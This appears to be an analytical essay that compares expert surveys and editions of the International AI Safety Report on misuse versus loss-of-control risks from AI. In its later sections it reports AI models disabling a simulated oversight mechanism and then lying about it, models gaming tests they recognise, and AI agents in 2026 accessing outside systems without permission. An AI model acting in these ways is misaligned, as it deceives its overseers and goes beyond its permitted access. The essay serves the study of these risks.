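Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that experts and the public were both highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, while the public was more worried than the experts about job loss. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reports that "strong majorities" of both groups were highly concerned about inaccurate information and that both were also worried about racial and gender bias in AI systems.

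KIRO 7 describes the concern as people "getting inaccurate information from AI", which sounds more like present harm than like the deliberate deception of a deepfake. It therefore may not support the AI Impacts result that false information is the most widely shared worry.

Pew's headline findings cover concerns about inaccurate information, bias and job loss. They support the part of the claim that says experts agree AI is already doing harm, but they don't cover loss of control, so they don't show whether the gap exists.

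Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a 2025 article in the *Journal of Risk Research* and grouped them by their overall pattern of answers about risks and benefits. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% were "ambiguous", 21% were positive, 10% were sceptical and almost nobody was indifferent.

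These groups show that many scientists who work on AI see large risks in it, often alongside high hopes. They don't show which risks the scientists had in mind. One scientist in the ambivalent group might fear surveillance, while another might fear a system that nobody can switch off. Measuring the gap would require the scientists' answers about individual risks, including loss of control.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Someone could choose that answer whether they were worried about misuse, misalignment or neither.

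A more promising way to measure the gap is to have experts judge a long list of specific scenarios. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, using 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause. Participants rated a random selection of them for likelihood, risk and benefit. According to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the statements looked about a decade ahead and ranged from AI systems that tutor students to machines that destroy humanity. The study mainly compares experts with the public. Comparing the experts' ratings across scenarios would be more informative about the endorsement gap, and separate ratings for likelihood and risk would avoid the main ambiguity in the AI Impacts concern scale.

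### The surveys side by side

Combining surveys that each measure one side does not measure the gap, because the surveys asked different people different questions in different years. The result also varies widely with the surveys chosen. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% were concerned about false information. Subtracting Field's 77% from that figure gives a gap of 9 points, while subtracting Michael and colleagues' 36% gives 50 points.

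The survey that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025 is a better source for recent opinion because its experts judged every risk by the same method. However, its category of dangerous capabilities mixes misuse with misalignment.

In the table below, "misuse" includes present harm where noted. The AI Impacts figures are the averages under the broad definition of misuse.

| Survey | Date | Sample | What respondents judged | Misuse | Misalignment | Can a gap be computed? |
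| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | Importance of managing each issue, 0–3 | 2.47 | 2.35 | Only between means: misuse leads by 0.12 |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Aug 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Cause of an existential catastrophe, if AI leads to one | 15–18%, or 30–36% with war | About 50% | Only in conditional probability: misalignment leads |
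| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 language-processing researchers | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | No comparable figure | 36% (may include reckless use) | No |
| AI Impacts | Oct 2023 | 1,345 AI researchers | Substantial or extreme concern about each scenario | 78% | 33–60% | Yes: misuse leads by 17 to 44 points |
| Pew Research Center | 2024 | 1,013 AI experts | High concern about inaccurate information | "Strong majorities" (mostly present harm) | None in the headline findings | No |
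| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 written answers from AI researchers | The one thing that worries them most | 29% | 7% | Only in salience: misuse leads by about 22 points before overlaps |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 AI experts | Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | None | 77% (any catastrophic risk) | No |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | Published 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | Overall risks and benefits | Not separated | Not separated | Not from the published groups |

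## How much could depend on who was asked, who answered and when?

The endorsement gap between misuse and misalignment comes from only one of these surveys, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023, and 85% of the people it contacted didn't answer. Those who did knew about AI, but not necessarily about propaganda, bioterrorism or policing. They also answered three years ago, before the AI incidents of 2026.

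### Response rates

To encourage replies, Grace and colleagues announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50, or an equivalent reward, for a questionnaire they estimated would take 16 minutes. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) paid nothing and sent two reminders.

| | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June–July 2024 |
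| --- | --- | --- |
| People emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Began the survey | 2,778 (13.8%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Responses kept for analysis | up to 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

"Began" means answering at least one question for AI Impacts and starting the questionnaire for UCL. The percentages are shares of everyone emailed.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares its response rate of 15% with 4% for UCL, which exaggerates the difference. The 15% leaves out addresses that didn't work and includes people who answered a single question, while the 4% covers only the responses UCL kept, as a share of all its emails. Counting finished questionnaires against emails sent, the rates are 13.2% and 5.3%, so AI Impacts still did more than twice as well. UCL's list also went back to papers from January 2020, so it probably contained more dead addresses than AI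 Impacts' list of people who had published the year before.

Payment probably explains part of that. Grace and colleagues first tried the survey on two pilot groups, each 5% of their list, and offered payment to only one. That group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered payment to everyone. Payment can also change who replies. A researcher with no interest in the future of AI may spend 15 minutes on a survey for $50 but not for free. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in answering their kind of questions are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly.

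Neither rate is unusual, but that doesn't make nonresponse less of a problem. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey of life scientists had a rate of 15.7%, and Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey of AI scientists had a rate of 8%.

### What would it take to erase the gap?

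Let *r* be the response rate, *G* the gap among people who responded and *N* the gap among people who didn't. The gap among everyone contacted is then *rG* + (1 − *r*)*N*. It is zero when

*N* = −*rG*/(1 − *r*).

A gap of 20 points is near the low end of the possible range in the AI Impacts ratings. With a response rate of 15%, there would be no gap among the researchers as a whole if *N* were −0.15 × 20/0.85, or about −3.5 points, which means non-respondents endorsed misalignment concerns just 3.5 points more often than misuse concerns.

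The next table gives the same figure for other cases. The gaps of 12 and 44 points are the smallest and largest that the published AI Impacts results allow, across both ways of sorting the scenarios. The other two response rates are included only for comparison, since neither of those surveys measured an endorsement gap.

| Response rate | Gap of 12 | Gap of 20 | Gap of 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
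| 4.3% (UCL, responses analysed) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| 15% (AI Impacts, 2023) | −2.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 |
| 56% (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020) | −15.3 | −25.5 | −56.0 |

The existing data don't rule out a figure of −3.5. AI Impacts has its respondents' answers and some public facts about people who didn't respond, but it doesn't know how those people would have rated the eleven scenarios.

However, the gap is less fragile than −3.5 makes it look. Respondents are at +20, so non-respondents would have to differ from them by 23.5 points to erase the gap. People who endorse both concerns or neither don't affect it, because they add equally to both shares. The gap comes entirely from people who endorse only one. Suppose 30% of respondents endorse only the misuse concern and 10% endorse only the misalignment concern, which gives the gap of 20 points. If there is no gap on the full list, the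 two groups must be equally common there, so the first must have replied three times as often as the second. If each made up 20% of the list, for example, their response rates would have been 22.5% and 7.5%.

That ratio depends on how many respondents endorse just one concern, not on the overall response rate. Two to one would be enough if 40% endorsed only one concern and 20% only the other, but it would take five to one if those shares were 25% and 5%. The published answers would show the real ratio for any pair of scenarios.

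Selection could account for the whole gap only if AI Impacts had attracted people who worry about misuse alone and put off people who worry about misalignment alone. It is hard to see why an invitation from a group known for its work on AI risk would do that. Critics of AI Impacts usually suspect the opposite bias, that people who fear an AI catastrophe are keener to take part, which would make the measured gap too small.

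The little evidence on why people refused points the same way. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them mentioned consequences of this kind of research that they expected and wanted to prevent, namely advocacy for slowing AI down and attention going to "long-term" risks instead of "systemic problems". Neither sounds like someone who worries about misalignment but not about misuse.

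*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the separate possibility that expert surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could widen or narrow the gap. Researchers who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to worry about losing control of it, but those who expect it to turn out well may worry less about every risk.

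### Sampling error is much smaller

Even if everyone who received the scenarios had been equally likely to reply, the gap would vary a little from one sample to the next. The same people rated both concerns, so we can't treat the two shares as results from separate surveys.

Let *a* be the share who endorse only misuse, *b* the share who endorse only misalignment and *n* the number of people who rated both. The standard error of the gap is

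√{[*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²]/*n*}.

With *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.10 and *n* = 1,345, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±3.2 points. For a 20-point gap, the standard error could be as low as 1.1 points (if nobody endorses misalignment alone) or as high as 2.7 (if everyone endorses exactly one of the two). Even at the high end, chance can't plausibly explain a 20-point gap.

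A bigger survey would reduce this margin but not the possible bias from non-response. If AI Impacts had invited ten times as many researchers and 15% had replied, the margin would be about one point, but the overall gap would still be zero if the gap among non-respondents were −3.5 points.

### What AI Impacts found when it looked for bias

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, and compared them using public information. Several kinds of people were less likely to respond than the average person on the list:

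- people working in industry, who were 61% as likely;
- women, who were 66% as likely;
- people with at least 1,000 citations, who were 69% as likely;
- people in Asia, who were 84% as likely.

These differences bias a result only if the groups hold different opinions. Grace and colleagues found that most such characteristics made little difference to respondents' views on when machines would outperform people at every task, or on how good or bad that would be for humanity. In the published version of the paper, they say seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. Surveying more highly cited authors would therefore have changed that result very little.

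Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave human extinction or lasting disempowerment a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. If researchers in Asia had replied as often as everyone else, the survey would probably have found slightly more concern about catastrophe.

None of these checks used the ratings of the eleven scenarios, so they could miss differences in the gap. For example, senior researchers might be just as pessimistic as junior ones about advanced AI but much less worried about deepfakes. Still, differences in response rates like these can't change the gap much by themselves. Women made up roughly one in ten of the researchers, so even if their gap differed from men's by 30 points, giving them their proper weight would move the overall figure by about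 one point. The correction for industry could be larger. It would be about three points if a quarter of the list worked in industry and their gap differed from everyone else's by 30 points.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the survey. She told Scientific American that she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that the survey mostly reached people who get less email or are keen to be heard, which would mean "more junior people". The citation figures suggest that she was right about who replies, but not that this skew made researchers look more worried about extreme outcomes than they are.

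Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because people who publish only at those conferences were never on the list. Many of them study discrimination and accountability, so including them would probably have raised the rating for bias. But they would have to be a large share of the sample to raise it much. If they made up 5% of the sample and endorsed the concern about bias 40 percentage points more often than other respondents, the overall figure would rise by only two points.

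### Did people leave when they saw the questions?

Sceptical researchers might also have opened the survey, seen questions about extinction and left. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. It adds that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out before the second question about extinction, and the least worried 5% of those who remained had skipped it, the median answer would still have been 5%.

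About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. With 2,778 respondents, that implies roughly 3,270 people looked and 490 left. Those who left could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

The gap can't be due to these 490 people leaving. If misuse led by 20 points among respondents, and everyone who left endorsed misalignment but not misuse, which is implausibly pessimistic, misuse would still lead by 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100, or 2 points, among everyone who looked. Thomas Dietterich declined because he disliked the focus on existential risk, so his absence is more likely to have narrowed the gap than widened it. The other 15,000 or so apparently never looked at the survey, and were mostly reacting to a vague invitation, a few names and affiliations, and links to earlier surveys. If they recognised AI Impacts, they could have guessed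 what the survey would ask about.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", described in the questionnaire as having a particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. This group can't account for the whole 20-point gap. Without them, the gap would be between 11 points (if they all endorsed only misuse) and 34 points (if they all endorsed only misalignment).

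Less is known about UCL's respondents. Of the people who started its survey, 30% didn't finish, compared with 5% for AI Impacts in 2023. The UCL paper also doesn't compare people who responded with people who didn't. If those who dropped out had different worries from those who finished, the shares for malicious use and existential risk could both be inaccurate.

### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

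Correcting for non-response would at best show what everyone on a list thinks. The choice of who belongs on the list can matter more than non-response.

Most respondents to Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field reported average answers separately for safety researchers, academics and people in industry, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

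| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
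| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while safety researchers differed widely from both on most statements. The whole sample averaged 3.13 for "overstated", just on the "agree" side of neutral. A sample made up half of safety researchers and half of academics would have averaged 2.42, on the "disagree" side, even if each group's answers stayed the same.

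The groups were closest on whether advanced AI systems will develop a drive for self-preservation. They were furthest apart on whether the risks are overstated and whether people could simply switch a badly behaved system off. So they seem to disagree mainly about how well people could cope with misaligned AI, and less about whether it will exist.

The safety researchers' column is very weak evidence, though. Every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, so it probably covers only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which is also Field's affiliation. The differences are too large to explain easily by chance, but we can't infer what safety researchers in general think from so few people, several of whom may know each other.

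Field didn't ask about misuse, so we can't calculate a separate gap for each group. Safety researchers may also be more worried than other researchers about engineered viruses. The best evidence on the gap among safety researchers is the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, in which safety and governance researchers thought misalignment was more likely than misuse to cause an existential catastrophe. If AI Impacts had surveyed only such researchers, misuse might not have ranked ahead of misalignment, at least for the gravest scenarios.

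### People who have thought more about AI risk

AI Impacts argues that its overall median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment isn't due to enthusiasts, because respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave 5%, while those who had thought a lot gave 9%. This is a good argument about the people who replied, but non-respondents who had thought little about the subject might have answered differently.

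In an appendix to their preprint, Grace and colleagues make a much more dramatic comparison, reporting that 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% conflicts with another table in the same appendix, where the median for both groups is 5%. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median would be above 10% too. The medians fit the rest of the paper better, and the 71% needs checking against the data before anyone quotes it.

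In Field's survey, the participants who were least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Stuart Russell's point about self-preservation. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. By contrast, anyone who has seen a deepfake understands the basic worry about false information. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which concerns researchers have come across, rather than what they would conclude if they knew both subjects equally well. Or researchers may have looked briefly at the arguments about misalignment and decided they weren't worth more time.

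### Forecasters and specialists in misuse

AI researchers are also not experts in forecasting. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the groups' median estimates, with 95% confidence intervals. Karger and colleagues also found that giving people example odds could greatly reduce their estimates.

| Group | Median | Interval |
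| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier forecasts) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups were small, with 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists across AI, nuclear and biological risks, and 15 general experts on existential risk. The interval for AI experts is so wide that the true ratio could be much lower or much higher than eight.

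Superforecasters have more practice at estimating probabilities, and AI experts know the technology, so a reader could reasonably prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction. Neither estimate measures the endorsement gap between misuse and misalignment, because the question covers extinction from AI by any route. If superforecasters also gave much lower odds than the experts to a catastrophe from AI misuse, the gap in percentage points would shrink, but misuse and misalignment might still rank in the same order.

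False information has the largest lead in the AI Impacts ratings, and here too the respondents were judging a subject outside their own field. Specialists in misinformation don't all share their alarm. In October 2023, the month of the survey, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier published *Misinformation reloaded?* in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, arguing that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and that demand limits their spread, so producing more would have little effect. They also doubted that more realistic or more personalised falsehoods would persuade many more people, because misinformation already works for its audience without being sophisticated.

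That argument comes from three researchers, not a poll of their field, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. But it shows how a specialist could agree that AI "makes it easy to spread false information" and still rate the scenario as deserving only a little concern. If most misinformation researchers agreed, the worry most widely shared by AI researchers would be one that specialists consider exaggerated. The same could be true of misalignment, depending on who counts as a specialist in it. Comparing AI researchers' views on both risks at least keeps the group the same, although those researchers may not be equally well informed about each.

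Even within AI research, who is asked affects which present harms come up. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as a worry, but only 18% of respondents were women. With equal numbers of men and women, about 6% would have named bias instead of 4.5%, and it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth.

### When the surveys took place

AI Impacts collected its ratings in October 2023, and UCL collected its written answers in June and July 2024. AI Impacts ran its next wave in December 2024, and Saeri and colleagues ran their expert study in late 2025. All of these came before the incidents of 2026, when AI agents belonging to several leading laboratories accessed outside computer systems without permission, some of them during safety tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July was one such case. A researcher who thought of loss of control as science fiction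 in 2023 might rate it differently now.

Concern about misalignment has not necessarily risen since then, as it didn't rise after the last big change in AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two open letters about the dangers of AI drew worldwide attention. Respondents brought forward their forecast for machines outperforming people at every task by 13 years. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

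Some of that fall may come from who answered. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and 559 of the 738 answered this question. In 2023 nearly everyone did. If the 179 who didn't answer in 2022 would all have given less than 10%, the share that year would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but those who had published at the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. So concern may have fallen or stayed about the same, and there is no evidence that it rose sharply.

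Unlike new chatbots and open letters, the 2026 incidents involve AI systems doing what nobody had authorised. They could also raise concern about misuse, because an agent that can break into a company by itself can do so for a criminal. But concern about misuse has less room to grow. Endorsement of the scenario about false information is already at 86%, so it can rise by only 14 points, while endorsement of the scenario about wrongly set goals is at 71% or less and has room to rise by at least 29. If the incidents made researchers much more worried about everything, the gap between those two scenarios would probably narrow.

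## What does the International AI Safety Report say about agreement on each risk?

Unlike the surveys, which count individual answers, the *International AI Safety Report* describes expert opinion in words. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

In the latest edition, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". They also describe disagreements about misuse, which count against the claim that experts agree about misuse and are split on loss of control. Their wording does seem to give the claim some support, since they don't use "varies greatly" for any kind of misuse.

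### Who writes it

The writers send early drafts to specialists in each subject, then a full draft to senior advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. They take up comments "where appropriate", so the reviewers don't necessarily agree with the final report. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it.

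According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel. The United States nominated a member for the 2025 edition but isn't among the countries listed for 2026. The panel gave only technical feedback.

The contributors have very different views. The senior advisers include Stuart Russell, whose argument about misalignment was put to respondents in the AI Impacts survey; Thomas Dietterich, who objected to that survey's focus on extinction; and Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as "normal technology". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft. Wording that remains after comments from such a mixed group is unlikely to be extreme, but we can't assume that each of them would have chosen it.

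The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* said that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Its disclaimer said that the report did not represent the chair's views, and the 2026 edition softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Chair Yoshua Bengio's public statements are more alarming than the report. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

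The report does not show how many people "some experts" refers to. The 2026 edition cites six works for the view that AI could plausibly cause human extinction and four for the view that this is implausible, but these counts don't measure how many experts hold each view. The report also includes numerical forecasts, prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, of what AI systems will be able to do, but they give no probability for any of the six risks below.

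### Six risks side by side

The 2026 edition has four sections on "malicious use", which corresponds to misuse, and two on "malfunctions". For each section, the table shows what the report treats as established, what it calls uncertain and what disagreement it describes. The report uses evidence published before December 2025.

| Risk | Established | Uncertain | Disagreement among experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
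| AI-generated content and crime (misuse) | Scams, blackmail and fake sexual images are "well-documented" | "Systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms remains limited" | "Little expert consensus" on how common AI-enabled extortion, sabotage and child sexual abuse material in schools are |
| Influence and manipulation (mostly misuse) | In experiments, AI is "often at least as effective as non-expert human participants" at persuasion | Real-world use is "documented but not yet widespread" | Researchers "disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation" |
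| Cyberattacks (misuse) | "Strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" | Whether attacks have become more frequent or severe because of AI | None reported on the main risk |
| Biological and chemical weapons (misuse) | AI can provide "detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons" | "Substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the risk | "Ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise |
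| Reliability (mostly present harm) | Failures "have already caused real-world harm" | How often groups of AI agents fail together in real use | None reported on the main risk |
| Loss of control | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | "Likelihood, nature, and timing" | Opinion on likelihood "varies greatly" |

The International AI Safety Report describes some expert disagreement about three of the four misuse risks, though it is often narrower than the disagreement about loss of control. On the fourth, cyberattacks, the only dispute it reports is about a side issue, whether security measures can stop people from secretly tampering with AI systems during development. Reliability is the other risk with no major dispute, but it isn't a misuse risk.

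Experts don't fully agree about misuse. In the case of biological weapons, they can agree that AI provides dangerous information and still disagree about whether it makes an attack much more likely. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab procedures, and some experts think AI makes it somewhat easier to develop a weapon than internet access alone does. Others point out that novices would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Early studies that compared people with and without AI help found little or no difference. A more recent study found that AI helped substantially, but it used harmless substitute tasks, as researchers often do because realistic experiments could break national security laws or weapons treaties.

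The evidence on manipulation is also weaker than the level of concern might suggest. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, compared with 9 after they talked to another person. But only around 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. False information was the most widely endorsed concern in the AI Impacts survey, yet there is little systematic evidence that AI has made much difference to it so far. The International AI Safety Report suggests that distributing content often costs more than producing it, and that people exposed to competing views may be harder to sway.

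The press release emphasizes misuse more than the report does. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report lists six highlights, three of which are about deepfakes, biological misuse and cyberattacks. None mentions loss of control by name, although the last says that some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

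### Existence, likelihood and evidence

"Experts disagree about this risk" can mean that they disagree about whether it exists, how likely it is or how much evidence there is.

The report describes no dispute about whether criminals misuse AI. Scammers have used cloned voices and deepfakes to trick executives into transferring millions. But some researchers dispute whether severe loss of control is a real possibility. They argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report does show more agreement about misuse than about loss of control, but this partly reflects the fact that only misuse has already happened.

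Disagreement about likelihood is easier to understand if we break the scenario into parts. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an AI system to cause loss of control:

- It has abilities that would let it undermine human control.
- It tends to use them that way.
- People deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

The probability that all three conditions hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the other two. Suppose one expert puts each of these at 80% and another puts each at 20%. The first expert's overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and the second's is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. They differ by a factor of 4 on each condition but by a factor of 64 overall. Opinion on loss of control could therefore vary greatly even if experts differed only moderately on each condition.

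The same would be true of a biological attack that kills millions, because the attackers would have to succeed at several steps. But the report doesn't describe how likely experts think such an attack is. For weapons, it discusses how much AI helps, while for loss of control, it discusses the likelihood of the severe outcome itself. The AI Impacts scenarios about false information and wrongly set goals have a similar mismatch. Expert opinion might also vary greatly on how likely AI-assisted terrorists are to cause a pandemic.

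Experts can also disagree about evidence. For AI-enabled extortion, they lack consensus on how common it already is. Victims are often too embarrassed or afraid to report it, and better reporting would do much to settle the question. For loss of control, much of the evidence is public, but experts can interpret it differently. In one experiment, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. One researcher may see this as an early warning, while another may see models following an extreme instruction in an artificial setting. Even if they agreed on what happened, they could disagree about what more capable systems would do.

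Experts also disagree about consequences that involve neither misuse nor misalignment, such as AI's effect on jobs. Bengio and colleagues write that economists "disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". Some expect modest effects, while others expect large falls in wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. As with loss of control, much depends on how capable AI becomes.

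### Has the wording on loss of control changed?

The main description of expert opinion is the same in both editions, but some of the details around it have changed.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion on likelihood | "Varies greatly" | "Varies greatly" |
| Positions described | "Implausible"; a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention; "likely to occur" | "Implausible"; "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |
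| Period | "Within the next several years" | None given |
| Today's systems | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | They "lack the capabilities" but are improving in relevant areas |
| Comparison with other risks | Probability is "particularly contested" | None |

The International AI Safety Report no longer includes the most confident position, that loss of control is likely. This doesn't show that fewer experts hold it, because the report may have merged it with the position that loss of control is likely enough to merit attention. Anyone who thinks it likely would also think it merits attention.

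The missing time limit also changes the question. Someone could think loss of control is implausible within the next few years but likely by the end of the century. That person would have been among the sceptics in the 2025 report, but it isn't clear which group they would belong to in the 2026 report.

The 2025 edition also reports a "broad consensus" among experts that existing systems couldn't cause loss of control, though they disagreed about future systems. The 2026 edition makes the same point about existing systems but doesn't mention a consensus.

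Between 2025 and 2026, the International AI Safety Report changed its account of the evidence more than its account of expert opinion. The 2025 report described "modest" advances in abilities that could undermine control. The 2026 report said that models regularly recognise when they are being tested and have become better at finding loopholes in the tests. Bengio told the news site Transformer that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year", as quoted in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). But stronger evidence won't necessarily bring opinions closer together, because everyone could become somewhat more worried and still disagree as much as before.

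The evidence on misuse also became stronger. The 2025 report described state-sponsored hackers as "actively exploring" AI, and the 2026 report cited strong evidence that they were using it. By 2025 one company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". By 2026 several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

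On present harms other than unreliability, the 2025 edition is more useful than the 2026 edition, whose narrower scope excludes bias and privacy. The 2025 edition describes several harms as "already well established", including scams, biased output and privacy violations. This is the report's clearest support for the claim that experts agree AI is already doing harm. Researchers still disagreed in 2025, however, about what counts as fair and whether an AI system could ever be completely fair.

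The team also published two updates to the *International AI Safety Report* between the annual editions, one in October 2025 on advances in AI capabilities and another in November. The February 2026 edition came after both, so it contains the writers' more recent description of opinion on loss of control.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

The 2026 edition came out before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when the writers knew of no cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human help. On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body created by the UN General Assembly and co-chaired by Bengio, published a brief on the incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the brief's main findings.

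In the press release, Bengio says that three conditions for loss of control came together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These closely match the three conditions in the 2026 report. The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today. The February report's description of current systems was much more reassuring.

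However, the two documents define loss of control differently. The panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The February report also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The attack on Hugging Face could meet the panel's definition for as long as it lasted, but it wouldn't meet the February one if OpenAI could stop the agents without extreme cost. Someone who compared the two without checking the definitions might conclude that expert opinion had changed more than it had.

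The brief doesn't predict severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, it doesn't indicate how many experts think severe loss of control is likely.

### Agreement about what to study

Experts seem to agree much more about whether to study loss of control. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety research that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July. It reports "a high level of expert agreement" on the priorities it lists. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

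The document has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control. It also lists research on loss of control and the oversight of AI development as a policy area, alongside cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and child safety. The priorities include tests that still work when an AI system can tell it is being tested, and ways to check oversight that developers have handed over to other AI systems. Because the list includes both misuse and loss of control, the document shows no gap in whether experts think each needs research.

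That doesn't mean the contributors consider loss of control likely. A researcher who puts the chance at 50% will want to study it, but so may one who puts it at 1%, because the consequences would be so severe. Even someone who thinks it is implausible may support research that could show this. For misuse, too, researchers can agree to measure how much AI helps novices develop biological weapons without agreeing that it helps them much.

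The reasons for studying each risk also differ. On child safety, Casper and Mindermann describe the science as "comparatively mature" and say the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Loss of control can be a research priority because so little about it is settled, including how to assess the risk reliably.

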